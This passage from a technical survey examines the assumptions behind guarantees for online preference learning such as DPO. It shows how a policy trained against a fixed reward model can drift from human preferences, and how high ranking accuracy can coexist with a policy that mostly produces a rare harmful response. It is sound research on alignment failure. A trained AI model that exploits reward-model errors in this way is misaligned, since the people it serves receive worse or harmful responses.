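The proofs also assume that the true reward belongs to the class of rewards the learner can represent. Cen and colleagues assume a linear reward, Wu and colleagues assume a finite list that includes the true one, and Zhang and colleagues assume both. Human judgement is unlikely to be linear in the features of a frozen language model. When the true reward lies outside the class, the learner fits an approximation that depends on which pairs it compared.

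**Exact optimisation.** The greedy learner finds the best fit to all past data after every comparison, but real training takes a limited number of gradient steps on large batches. In Wills and colleagues' bound for DPO, an optimisation error simply adds to the final loss. Kang's argument, however, requires the exact best fit, because it relies on wrong rewards fitting the data worse than the true one.

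VPO and XPO avoid the infeasible search for an exploring policy, but the theory still assumes that the learner solves the whole optimisation problem. Greedy learning needs no uncertainty estimate, which is its main practical advantage.

### When a reward model supplies the labels

Every theorem assumes that new labels come from the source whose preferences define the true reward. In most experiments with language models, this source is a fixed reward model, which Cen and colleagues explicitly allow. The theorems still hold, but the "true reward" is then the reward model's own score.

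To see what this means for people, let $r_H$ be the human reward, $r_M$ the reward model's, and $\pi_H^*$ the best policy for people. If the trained policy $\hat\pi$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best value under $r_M$, then its gap under $r_H$ is at most

$$\epsilon + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H^*}\big[r_H - r_M\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[r_M - r_H\big].$$

This follows from adding and subtracting the values under $r_M$, since the KL penalties cancel. More comparisons reduce only $\epsilon$. The second term is how much the reward model underrates the responses that people would like best, and the third is how much it overrates the trained policy's responses. If these two terms are 0.2 and 0.8, the trained policy could be 1 unit worse than the best one for people, even after unlimited training.

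Exploration can increase the third term. It directs the policy towards unusual responses, which are probably also rare in the reward model's training data, and a fixed reward model cannot correct its errors on them.

Many pipelines always mark the higher-scoring response as chosen. No finite reward gap fits such labels exactly, and Wills and colleagues exclude them by assumption. For the theorems to apply, a developer has to draw the label at random, marking $y_1$ as chosen with probability $\sigma(r_M(x,y_1) - r_M(x,y_2))$.

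The number of comparisons is also the wrong quantity to minimise here, because a reward model can compare more responses with little extra compute. The guarantees are most relevant when people or objective tests provide the labels, as in DEPO's programming experiment.

### Accurate preferences and better responses

Even with correct human labels, a low DPO loss does not ensure good responses. Wills and colleagues relate the loss to "contextual preference accuracy", the share of comparisons in which training has made the preferred response more likely, relative to the other one, than it was under the reference policy. If the loss is $\delta$ above its minimum, this accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$ below the best possible. An excess loss of 0.005 therefore lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

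The measure depends on how training changes the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. If the reference policy generates a bad response 100 times as often as a good one and training reduces this to 50 times, the pair counts as correct, even though the trained policy still generates the bad response far more often.

A policy can also have high ranking accuracy and still make serious errors on rare responses. Suppose the reference policy gives a good response 50% of the time, a poor one 49.9% and a harmful one 0.1%. If developers sample pairs from this policy, only 0.4% of the pairs with two different responses include the harmful one. A trained policy that ranks good above poor, but harmful above both, therefore has 99.6% accuracy on these pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit reward for the harmful response that is 1 unit above the good one's multiplies its probability relative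 to the good one by $e^{10}$, compared with the reference policy. If the poor response's implicit reward is 1 unit below the good one's, the trained policy gives the harmful response about 98% of the time.

Such a failure requires errors on some pairs, because if training moved every possible pair in the right direction, probability would shift consistently from worse responses to better ones and the average reward could not fall. But a dataset covers only a small part of the possible pairs, and accuracy on it weights each pair by how often the old policy produced it. After training changes the policy, the rare pairs may be the ones that matter. New comparisons of the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's would reveal the harmful response almost immediately, provided the labeller recognises it.
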